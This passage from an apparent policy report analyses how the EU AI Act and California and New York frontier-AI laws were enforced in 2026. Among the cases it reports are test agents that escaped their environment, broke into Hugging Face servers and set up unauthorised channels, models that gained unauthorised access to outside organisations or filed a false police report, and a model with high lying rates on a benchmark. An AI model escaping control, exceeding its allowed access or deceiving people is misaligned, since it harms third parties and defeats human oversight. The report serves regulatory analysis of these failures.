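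In its November review, METR publicly questioned whether Anthropic's models were still below a threshold. This was presumably unwelcome to Anthropic, so it is some evidence against the charge that METR cannot be critical. The point about authority is harder to answer, because METR can publish an unfavourable conclusion but cannot make Anthropic change anything or stop it from ending the arrangement.

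Payment creates a similar problem for auditors. An Illinois auditor's fee cannot depend on this year's result, but the developer can hire a different auditor next year. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people re-measure a sample of the readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

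Illinois could copy the random assignment and central fund by amending its law. Re-measuring would be harder, because the state would need someone able to repeat a model evaluation. Another remedy is to supervise the auditors. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. It also describes a Virginia law that orders a study of a similar system. With licensing, officials would judge a few auditors instead of every developer. That would take fewer officials, but they would still have to recognise a competent audit.

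### Audits without a standard

The Illinois Act requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for financial statements, but auditors of frontier model safety mostly have general methods for checking records and controls. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that the science has not kept up with talk of auditing. There are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, and companies rarely make standardised claims that someone could cleanly verify or refute.

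NYU Stern's centre considers the industry groups' similar objection weak. It points out that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law could create demand for auditors and methods. It also stresses that SB 315 requires only a check against the developer's own framework, not a judgement on whether a model is safe. An auditor doesn't need a theory of how AI systems might escape control to establish that a promised test did not take place.

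This answers much of Cotra's objection as applied to Illinois, but it does so by accepting a modest audit. An audit proves little if the framework it checks against is weak. NYU Stern's centre gives the example of a developer that writes "we may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor could find it had violated. The centre wants the Illinois agency to issue guidance on what an adequate audit involves, and other states to set standards for the frameworks themselves. Governments would need enough expertise to write both.

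Common rules for the conditions outside evaluators work under are easier to agree on than methods for measuring risk. Transluce will use AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, to document its working conditions at OpenAI. Such records would let officials compare what different evaluators could see and publish, even if the officials could not judge the tests.

Outside auditors should save a state the most work in finding promises that developers have broken. If an auditor reports that a developer skipped a biological test, the Attorney General has a lead that would otherwise have to come from a whistleblower or a journalist, and needs little technical knowledge to follow it up. A report that finds no problems is harder to use, because the state has to trust that the auditor looked in the right places or ask an expert to check a sample of the work. The Illinois Act doesn't guarantee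 the state access to such an expert or to the unredacted report.

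## How the laws were applied in 2026

In February 2026, less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it. That summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computer systems, and the European Commission and California's Attorney General took action. None of their steps required a government to test a model. New York could not use the RAISE Act because it was not yet in force.

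### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks how AI companies change and break their safety policies, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards promised in its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reports in the Fortune article *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that this was the first model OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity risk. The framework requires safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. If OpenAI left these out, it may have broken SB 53's rule that large developers must follow their own frameworks.

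OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring these safeguards only when a model combines high cybersecurity risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous, and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model. It had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

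Settling the dispute would first require interpreting the framework, which a lawyer can do. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, read the documents and found no ambiguity. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own account, that two other commentators agreed. OpenAI's clarification could itself cause legal trouble, because SB 53 requires a developer to publish and justify any material change to its framework. The Attorney General could argue that the clarification was really a material change.

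If OpenAI's reading is right, the case depends on how autonomous the model was, and the evidence on that is mixed. OpenAI's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, reports that the model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks (80%), compared with 53% for its predecessor. An attack counted as completed if any of 16 attempts succeeded. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which the security company Irregular used to test the model's ability to plan and carry out attacks with many stages. A state lawyer could cite the simulated attack results against OpenAI, but would need an expert to judge whether they outweigh the CyScenarioBench result.

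The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Gallagher points out that no independent body can resolve such a dispute before a model's release.

The Midas Project made its allegation without any testing, by comparing OpenAI's framework with its system card, as supporters of SB 53 had hoped outsiders would do. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said the law sets a very low floor because developers can "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" of their choice. The case shows that even a developer's own plan can be hard to enforce if a key term in it has no agreed measure.

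### Disputes with other developers

Gallagher describes a similar dispute with Google. On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further safety evaluations.

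A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this new model from the start. If so, Google may have been required to publish a transparency report on February 12. The jump in the score doesn't prove this, because giving the same model longer to reason can also raise its score. Google's internal records would probably show which model Deep Think used, and the Attorney General could subpoena them without running any tests.

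Violations of numerical commitments are harder to dispute. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a framework that committed it not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK benchmark. One week later, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a coding model, but the conflict was clear without rerunning the benchmark. Under SB 53, a state lawyer could build a case from the two numbers and the text of the framework.

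SB 53 also lets developers abandon promises made outside their binding framework. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the main commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Anthropic published a separate document to comply with SB 53, which Gallagher criticises for defining levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. An investigator would therefore have had little to enforce. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "enormous" pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Still, any developer that both sets a threshold and runs the test faces this kind of pressure.

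### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a more capable unreleased model. It tested them with reduced safeguards to measure what they could do. Agents running on the models escaped from the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers, as Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*.

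According to Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in a report published on August 26 that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, gained full administrative access to one and reached a limited amount of private data. OpenAI found no harm to its own customers' data or to the availability of its products.

According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI claims it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

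Anthropic had comparable incidents. One of its models gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations, according to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026), from a private lawsuit, cites press reports that an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and that another got around a paywall to reach vote-count data from the state of Georgia. It also lists two more incidents involving OpenAI's agents, which tried to hack a university's digital library and got into an Australian government health database.

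The attack on Hugging Face reopened the question of whether OpenAI was following its framework. OpenAI had promised to halt further development of any model that reached "Critical", its highest level of risk, until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can independently find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Several experts told Fortune that the models appeared to have reached this level. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions about the threshold, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish what it learned.

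Fortune's July article calls the framework a voluntary commitment, but under SB 53 a failure to halt development could now be a violation. The attack gave outsiders stronger evidence of the models' abilities than most evaluations do, because the target was a real company, but it did not settle whether the models had crossed the framework's threshold. Johnston thought that on a plain reading they had, but also noted that the framework refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the ones the agents used may not have been severe enough. An expert would have to judge the severity of those flaws and the strength of Hugging Face's defences.

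The attack also weakened OpenAI's defence from February, that a lack of long-range autonomy made the extra safeguards unnecessary. OpenAI's agents had now worked independently for days, which looks like long-range autonomy. This does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model, had the same ability, but OpenAI could no longer use that defence for its newer models.

### The Commission's requests for information

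The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information a few weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. Most accounts give the date as August 24, and one gives August 29. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President, said in October that the requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. They covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

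Virkkunen did not name the companies. Constantin cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, and that the Commission was investigating both over their agents' attacks. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient.

The AI Office could ask about all three subjects without testing a model. To check external evaluation, an official can ask who tested the model, for how long and with which safeguards switched off, then compare the answers with the Code of Practice, which both companies have signed. Judging whether a test environment is secure takes more expertise, but the AI Safety unit has that expertise.

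The requests could also lead to a government test later, because the AI Office can test a model for compliance if a company's answer to a formal request is insufficient. Documents that a company volunteers probably do not count as such an answer, so the Office needed to make a formal request first to keep that option open.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, according to Reuters. The Commission would not need a test to open them, or to fine a company for failing to mitigate a risk or for giving incomplete answers, but it would need one to order a company to mitigate a risk.

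### The dispute over the research exemption

OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to argue that the EU AI Act does not cover what happened. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market. Constantin reports that some lawyers interpret this to mean that internal testing is outside the Commission's authority.

The argument is weakest for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had already released it, so a test of it in July was not testing before release. OpenAI could reply that its agents ran on experimental versions with different safeguards, and that each version was a separate model not yet on the market. But if that were accepted, any developer could exempt a model from the Act during a test by changing its safeguards, which would make the duty to evaluate models much weaker.

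The unreleased model is a harder case for the Commission, which has at least three answers:

- Article 55 covers risks that stem from the development of a systemic-risk model, which would mean little if the Act ignored everything before release. A developer could reply that the words refer to further work on a model already on sale.
- The exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked real servers. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so an accidental escape fits it badly.
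- The Commission counts some internal use as placing a model on the market, although internal testing alone would probably not qualify.

The first answer is the most persuasive because it rests on the wording of the duty the Commission would enforce. But it is uncertain whether the Act covers unreleased models, and the Court of Justice may have to decide. Developers often test their most capable models with the fewest safeguards, months before anyone outside the company can use them. If the exclusion covers this period, the Act's protection begins only after some of the most dangerous work is over. More evaluation capacity would not help the AI Office settle this, since the dispute is about what the law means.

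### Why California's incident rule did not apply

SB 53 expressly covers risks from a developer's internal use of its models, so California did not face the question of whether its law applied to such use. But the state said that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

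A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt, and the known harm was to servers and data. The damage was also far below the level of a catastrophic risk.

The only remaining category was the one for deceptive models. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had bypassed restrictions and set up unauthorised communication channels. This behaviour might qualify if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The exception for behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit may not apply, because OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking, and presumably not to see whether agents would escape and attack a real company. A regulator with technical staff could have pursued this question. The other categories required checking only whether anyone was hurt and how much damage the agents did.

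New York's identical definition would have led to the same result if the RAISE Act had been in force.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, blamed the choice of the narrower law, telling Pho that Governor Newsom had made a mistake in vetoing SB 1047. That bill would have required developers to report, within 72 hours, an incident in which a model acted autonomously without a user's request and demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. The attack would probably have met that definition, although the developer could have disputed whether the risk had increased.

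In August, OpenAI called for California to strengthen SB 53. A simple amendment would require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. That would have covered the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three intrusions, and the Office of Emergency Services (OES) could have applied it without evaluating a model. A broader rule covering every loss of control would give the state more warning, but OES would also receive reports of many minor events inside companies and would need technical staff to sort them.

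### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after the attack, as Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. On November 16, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court, accusing them of knowingly developing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public.

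Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", saying that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. OpenAI had told the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. Bonta alleges that these statements were misleading and that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report, adds that one of these policies was the continuous monitoring described in the Preparedness Framework.

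OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Radar Digital, only 27 of these incidents were public when Bonta sued, and not all of them were necessarily successful attacks on outsiders. In one incident, agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications", and by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. (He served one of the subpoenas on September 30, according to Headwaters Wire.) The state therefore learned how many times OpenAI had lost control, but not enough about what happened each time. A lawsuit gives the state stronger tools because a judge can order a party to hand over evidence.

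The complaint is less convincing where Bonta objects that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards when it experiments with its models, because removing them is a normal part of testing what a model can do, including under the EU's Code of Practice. The stronger criticism is that OpenAI removed them without an environment that could contain the models or monitoring that would detect an escape.

#### The role of SB 53

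The first page of the complaint cites two older laws, California's Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance section of the state's Civil Code, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter, because the state can sue under the Unfair Competition Law over a breach of another statute. The complaint's claims that OpenAI broke its own policies and misdescribed its safeguards closely resemble two things that SB 53 prohibits.

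The older laws have some advantages for the state. SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, whereas under the Unfair Competition Law the state need only show that a statement was likely to mislead the public. The state can also ask for more than money, and Bonta wants an injunction, the surrender of gains from the unlawful conduct, and an end to the alleged nuisance. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court largely upheld an order that made former lead paint manufacturers pay to remove a hazard they had knowingly promoted. A similar order might require OpenAI to change how it runs its tests, a remedy that SB 53 does not expressly provide.

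The penalty for each violation is $2,500 for each of the two defendants, compared with up to $1 million under SB 53. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. The table shows some hypothetical ways of counting, using the figures for agents and actions from Headwaters Wire's summary of the complaint.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for both defendants |
|---|---|---|
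| The attack as a whole | 1 | $5,000 |
| Each loss of control during testing | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that attacked Hugging Face | About 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each action the agents took in the attack | About 17,600 | $88 million |

The state would need 200 violations to reach SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. Even the largest figure in the table is small for OpenAI, so an injunction would probably matter more than the fine.

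#### The evidence and OpenAI's reply

Bonta could bring this case without testing a model. Hugging Face had discovered the attack, OpenAI had published a report on it, and OpenAI's evaluations had already shown that its models were skilled at hacking. At trial, the state will probably need experts to explain what a secure test environment looks like. Computer security specialists can do much of that, and they are easier to find than people who know how to elicit a model's abilities.

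OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told NPR that the suit "appears to target OpenAI specifically" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company also said it had strengthened its safety mechanisms, published reports on the incidents and developed ways to detect agents that disobey their instructions.

Some evidence supports the first point. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit evaluator, told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them. If OpenAI's methods were normal for the industry, it may be harder to show that they were unreasonable. But neither common practice nor the improvements since July answer the claim that OpenAI told the public its monitoring was better than it was, although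 the improvements may affect what a judge orders OpenAI to do. The court has not yet ruled on any of the allegations.

A few days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen and the Irreplaceable Education Fund, brought a similar suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. That law requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property, which may be difficult for these groups because no agent attacked them. Private plaintiffs also cannot seek SB 53's penalties.

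Their claim is also much broader than Bonta's. They argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their AI systems, and they want an injunction. To grant one, a judge would have to decide what testing and safeguards are good enough, which SB 53 leaves to the developers.

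## How much technical judgement each law needs to find a breach

How much technical expertise a regulator needs depends on what it has to prove. Regulators made considerable progress in 2026 without testing a model, because their cases concerned missing information, broken promises and attacks that had already happened. It would be harder to bring a case against a developer that files the required documents and keeps its promises but runs a weak test.

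### Four kinds of finding

A regulator that accuses a developer of breaking one of the three laws may have to show any of four things:

- A document is missing. The developer did not file a report, answer a question or give access when the law required it. An official with a list of deadlines can establish this.
- Conduct differed from the document. The developer promised a test and did not run it, or gave a false account of it. An investigator needs the logs and has to work out what the promise meant.
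- A test was not good enough. The regulator has to know which methods were available and whether a better one could have changed the result.
- The model is dangerous. The regulator needs a sound test, and also a view on who might misuse the model, whether safeguards would stop them and how much harm they could do.

The table places the main duties on this scale. An asterisk marks duties from the Code of Practice, which apply only to developers that have signed it.

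| What the regulator must show | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A document is missing | Notify the Commission of a model above the threshold; submit a model report*; report serious incidents; answer information requests; give access for official tests | Publish a framework and transparency reports; send summaries of internal-use risk; report critical safety incidents | Same as California, plus the ownership disclosure statement |
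| Conduct differed from the document | Follow the safety framework*; keep binding commitments | Follow the framework; do not mislead anyone about following it | Same as California |
| A test was not good enough | Evaluate models to the state of the art | No direct duty, but a misleading claim about risk can raise the question | Same as California |
| The model is dangerous | Mitigate systemic risk, including when the Commission orders it | No duty | No duty |

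Some duties don't fit the scale neatly. The EU's cybersecurity duty also requires a judgement about adequacy, but ordinary security specialists can make it. A breach of California's ban on punishing whistleblowers leads to an employment dispute, which can be judged without knowledge of AI models. Reporting an incident is simple paperwork once someone is hurt, but it takes an expert to judge whether a model's deception of its developer counts as an incident.

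The ranking by technical judgement is not strict. When AI agents break into a real company, the danger is clear without a laboratory test, but specialists may argue for months over whether a test should have allowed five attempts or fifty.

The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists two late amendments that changed how much technical judgement is needed to find a breach. One reduced it by limiting some categories of critical safety incident to events that actually cause harm, so officials can usually check whether anyone was hurt instead of assessing a risk. The other increased it by exempting a developer's misleading statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The Attorney General now has to be ready to argue about whether a statement was reasonable, which may depend on the quality of a test.

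New York's lawmakers dropped the ban on unreasonable risk, the only duty in their bill that depended directly on whether a model was dangerous. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* calls this perhaps the most significant change to the bill.

### A weak test with a reassuring score

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to add stricter safeguards before releasing a model that solves at least 20 of 100 tasks measuring how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer gives the model one attempt at each task, without tools. The model solves 12, and the developer releases it with the usual safeguards. An outside group then runs the same tasks on the same version of the model, with tools and several attempts at each task, and the model solves 35.

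A Wilson interval shows how far luck in the choice of tasks could have affected each score. It treats the 100 tasks as a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, and gives a range of plausible success rates for the whole pool:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of tasks solved, n is 100, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

| Tester | Tasks solved | 95% interval | Position relative to the 20% threshold |
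|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 12 | 7.0% to 19.8% | Just below |
| Outside group | 35 | 26.4% to 44.7% | Entirely above |

The developer can truthfully report that its whole interval lies below the threshold. With one more solved task, the interval would have reached 21%. But the formula accounts only for luck in the choice of tasks, not for weak elicitation, so a poor test can produce a result that looks statistically sound. The gap between the two scores is about four times its standard error, so chance does not plausibly explain it. Whether the developer broke a law is a separate question, and the answer differs between the three laws.

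### What the AI Office would have to prove

To fine the developer for a poor evaluation, the Commission would have to show that better methods were established at the time of the test and that the developer intentionally or negligently failed to use them.

If the developer has signed the Code, officials could learn from its model report that it allowed the model one attempt and no tools. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the Code requires elicitation to at least match what a would-be attacker could do, and this test falls short of that. The AI Office could therefore build a case without rerunning the test, but it would need a witness to testify that careful evaluators were already using tools and repeated attempts.

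The developer could argue, among other defences, that the outside group gave the model hints or marked its answers generously. To check, officials would need a biologist to read the transcripts from both tests. If the model report contains too few random samples, the European Commission can ask a signatory for a "sufficiently large number" more.

The developer could also blame the wording of the prompts. *Bounding the Black Box* cites a finding that small changes in wording make leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests in 5 to 20% of cases. On a test of 100 tasks, this could account for much of the gap. But it is a poor excuse, because an attacker can easily reword a prompt and a good test would have tried several wordings.

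The developer would have a better defence if the outside group's method did not exist when the developer ran its test, because it may then have met the standard at the time. It would still have to update its model report once it learned that its assessment was materially inaccurate, and a missing update is much easier to prove than a bad test.

The developer might also present the gap between 12 and 20 as a safety margin. The Code requires that margin to reflect, among other things, how accurate similar past assessments have been. If outsiders had roughly tripled the developer's score on its previous model too, an 8-point margin would be hard to justify. If the report gave no reason for the margin, the AI Office could object to the omission without knowing what the right margin was.

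Under the European Commission's procedural regulation, once the Commission has sent its preliminary findings, the developer can name outside technical experts to read a mostly unredacted version of the Commission's file. An AI Office case with weak technical reasoning would probably not withstand their review.

The Commission could not order added safeguards based on the outside group's score alone, because it needs its own evaluation to do so. It could appoint the outside group to run that evaluation if the group were independent enough.

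The Code also makes it more likely that someone will produce a score of 35. After releasing a model, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days. Neither state law gives outsiders this kind of access, but a state's Attorney General can read what they publish.

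### When California would have a case

On the facts so far, California has no case. The developer ran the test it had promised and reported the result honestly, and the score was below its own threshold. The outside group's result does not change what the developer promised. Small changes to the facts would give the Attorney General stronger grounds for a case.

| What the developer promised or claimed | What happened | Does California have a case? | Does it need an expert? |
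|---|---|---|---|
| To run the 100-task test before release | It ran the test, with one attempt per task | No | No |
| To allow five attempts per task | It allowed one | Yes, for a broken promise | No |
| To use state-of-the-art elicitation | It allowed one attempt, without tools | Possibly, for a broken promise | Yes |
| That the model could not help anyone make a weapon | It already knew of the score of 35 | Probably, for a misleading statement | Perhaps, to confirm the result |
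| That the model could not help anyone make a weapon | It knew only of its own score of 12 | Uncertain | Yes |

If a developer's framework promised state-of-the-art elicitation, a Californian court would have to decide, as the AI Office does in Europe, whether the developer's elicitation met that standard. A developer that writes one framework for every market might well make that promise, because the Code requires it. California would then need the same expertise as the AI Office, but would lack the AI Office's power to demand access to the model.

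SB 53 excuses a misleading statement made in good faith only if it was also reasonable. An executive who sincerely believed the score of 12 would still have acted unreasonably if any competent evaluator would have distrusted it. An internal email could settle the matter more easily than an expert could. If an engineer had warned that the model solved 30 tasks when given tools, the company would struggle to defend its claim.

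Once the outside group publishes its result, repeating the claim becomes much riskier. But SB 53 requires the developer to test again only if it promised in its framework to do a new assessment when such evidence appeared.

### What New York rules could change

Under the RAISE Act alone, the outcomes from January 2027 would be nearly the same. One difference is that a framework omitting the number of attempts might not meet New York's "in detail" requirement. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents this requirement as one of the protections that go beyond California's law. DIGIT could cite this as evidence that lawmakers meant "in detail" to require more than California does.

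DIGIT could add further requirements by regulation. If it required developers to publish their test conditions, this developer would have to state "one attempt, no tools" next to its result of 12, and leaving that out would count as a missing document.

A second rule could require developers to disclose any credible outside result above one of their thresholds and explain why it differs from their own. DIGIT would have to decide which outside groups are credible, but not whose result was right. The developer could no longer ignore the 35, and a false explanation could be a misleading statement.

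DIGIT could also borrow from its parent, the Department of Financial Services, which makes financial companies certify each year that they comply with its cybersecurity rules. In 2021, National Securities Corporation agreed to pay $3 million after it certified compliance without having some of the login protections the rules require. A similar rule for AI could make a senior executive sign a statement that the company ran its tests as its framework describes. Executives tend to ask more questions before they sign a statement that could later prove false.

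Each of these rules would turn part of a technical dispute into a question about a document. None would make a weak test itself illegal, and a rule that did would have a doubtful legal basis.

### Whether broken promises are easier to prove

Courts routinely compare promises with conduct, so much of the state laws' enforcement can rely on ordinary legal skills. Privacy law provides the best precedent. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began policing online privacy by suing companies that broke their own privacy policies, although no general federal law specified what those policies had to contain. Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), argue that these cases gradually became something close to a body of law, with minimum standards that companies follow even where they have promised little. If AI law developed in the same way, the states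 could start with cases about broken promises and build expertise over time.

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) argues that requiring companies to write and follow their own plans can work well where companies differ a lot and the government cannot easily measure results, because companies know more about their own risks. Frontier AI fits that description. But the approach is harder to enforce when officials cannot tell a good plan from a poor one, and the state laws do not require them to make that judgement.

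Outsiders can supply some of the missing expertise. Researchers can test public models, and employees can hand over logs. Rival developers are the most capable outsiders because they know how to elicit a model's abilities. They have a commercial reason to embarrass a competitor, but also a reason to stay quiet, because a strict reading of the competitor's framework could soon apply to their own.

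This argument works only for clear promises. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about the meaning of "long-range autonomy", for which OpenAI had no definitive measure. The FTC had the same difficulty when it moved from cases about broken promises to cases about weak security. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to maintain a reasonable data security programme, because the order did not specify what the laboratory had to do. A state that accused a developer of failing to test "appropriately" could face a similar objection.

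Disclosure also protects people only if someone competent reads it. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandatory disclosure usually fails because people neither read nor understand what companies tell them. They were writing mainly about consumers, and safety frameworks have a more expert audience. Still, financial disclosures work partly because analysts and short sellers (investors who bet on a share price falling) can make money by finding flaws in them. There is no similar profit in noticing that a weapons test allowed only one attempt, so checking safety disclosures falls mostly to non-profit groups with few staff.

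### How much the EU can enforce on paper

The AI Office does not need to judge a test to act on a late model report, an evasive answer or a refusal to give access. An office with few evaluators could begin with these breaches, since the European Commission's official text sets no lower maximum fine for them than for breaches that require judging a test.

Unlike the state laws, the Code requires signatories to review their safety frameworks at least once a year and record every time they failed to follow them and why. The AI Office can request this record, which makes these failures easier to find. In California, the Attorney General would usually have to discover them through a whistleblower, an outside researcher or a subpoena.

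The developer also has to give the first explanation, whether it follows the Code or must show under Article 55 (as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu) that it complies by other means. Officials can reject an explanation with an obvious flaw even if they could not have run a better test themselves.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, shows both the value and the limits of this approach. Christoph describes how the Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of the Act applying to the largest platforms, and argues that other companies took the law more seriously as a result. Two years later, in December 2025, the Commission issued the first fine under the Act, charging X €120 million over its misleading verification badges, its advertising archive and its barriers to researchers seeking data. These were mostly transparency issues.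 The Commission had not yet decided whether X did enough to reduce the risks from illegal content and disinformation, a question closer to the duty to evaluate and mitigate.

Checking paperwork therefore does not enforce the duty that distinguishes the EU's law. If the AI Office only checked that reports arrived on time, the AI Act would work much like the Californian law with larger fines. Christoph warns of a framework that produces paperwork without useful safety information, in which case the EU would have lost credibility for no benefit.

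The AI Office could reduce the expertise needed for each case by publishing the ongoing guidance that the Code's drafters called for on artificialintelligenceact.eu. If the guidance specified that weapons tests should normally allow several attempts with tools, officials could check the developer's test against it. They would still need expertise to write the guidance and keep it current.

### Experience in banking and aviation

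Bank supervisors have dealt with a similar problem since Basel II, a set of international rules agreed in 2004, let large banks use their own models to estimate how risky their loans were. A lower estimate meant that a bank needed less capital. Unlike the American states, the supervisors judged the methods, because they had to approve the models. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig found that German banks' loans under this system defaulted more often than the models predicted, even though supervisors had approved the models. The banks also charged higher interest on those loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk.

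Regulators responded with a floor on risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines how much capital a bank needs. Under later rules, a bank's own model can reduce this figure to no less than 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. An AI regulator could set a similar floor. If a standard testing procedure gave the model in the invented case a score of 35, the same ratio would make the developer's result count as at least 25, which is above its threshold of 20. The regulator would need much less expertise to apply the procedure than to write it. However, the procedure would need frequent revision, because models outgrow tests within a year or two, whereas loans change slowly.

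*Bounding the Black Box* explains that aviation engineers first determine how likely a critical system may be to fail. The DO-178 standard then requires a traceable record that the software does what its designers intended. According to the article, investigators have never blamed a commercial crash on a failure in software certified under this standard. This safety record strongly supports checking documents carefully, but the approach depends on someone having set the right requirements.

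The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator cannot judge a design for itself. Two crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software responded to faulty data from a single sensor. The software largely worked as designed, but the design was flawed. The US Federal Aviation Administration had left much of the certification work to Boeing, and an international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the agency knew too little about the system to assess it independently. A state official who confirms that a developer followed a weak framework would be in much the same position.

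Aviation regulators must approve an aircraft before it can carry passengers, so unanswered questions delay the manufacturer. None of the AI regulators has this advantage. In the EU, a developer can release a model without approval, so unanswered questions mostly delay the AI Office's case against the developer. Placing the burden of explanation on the developer is therefore less useful than it would be under a licensing system.

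### Depending less and protecting more

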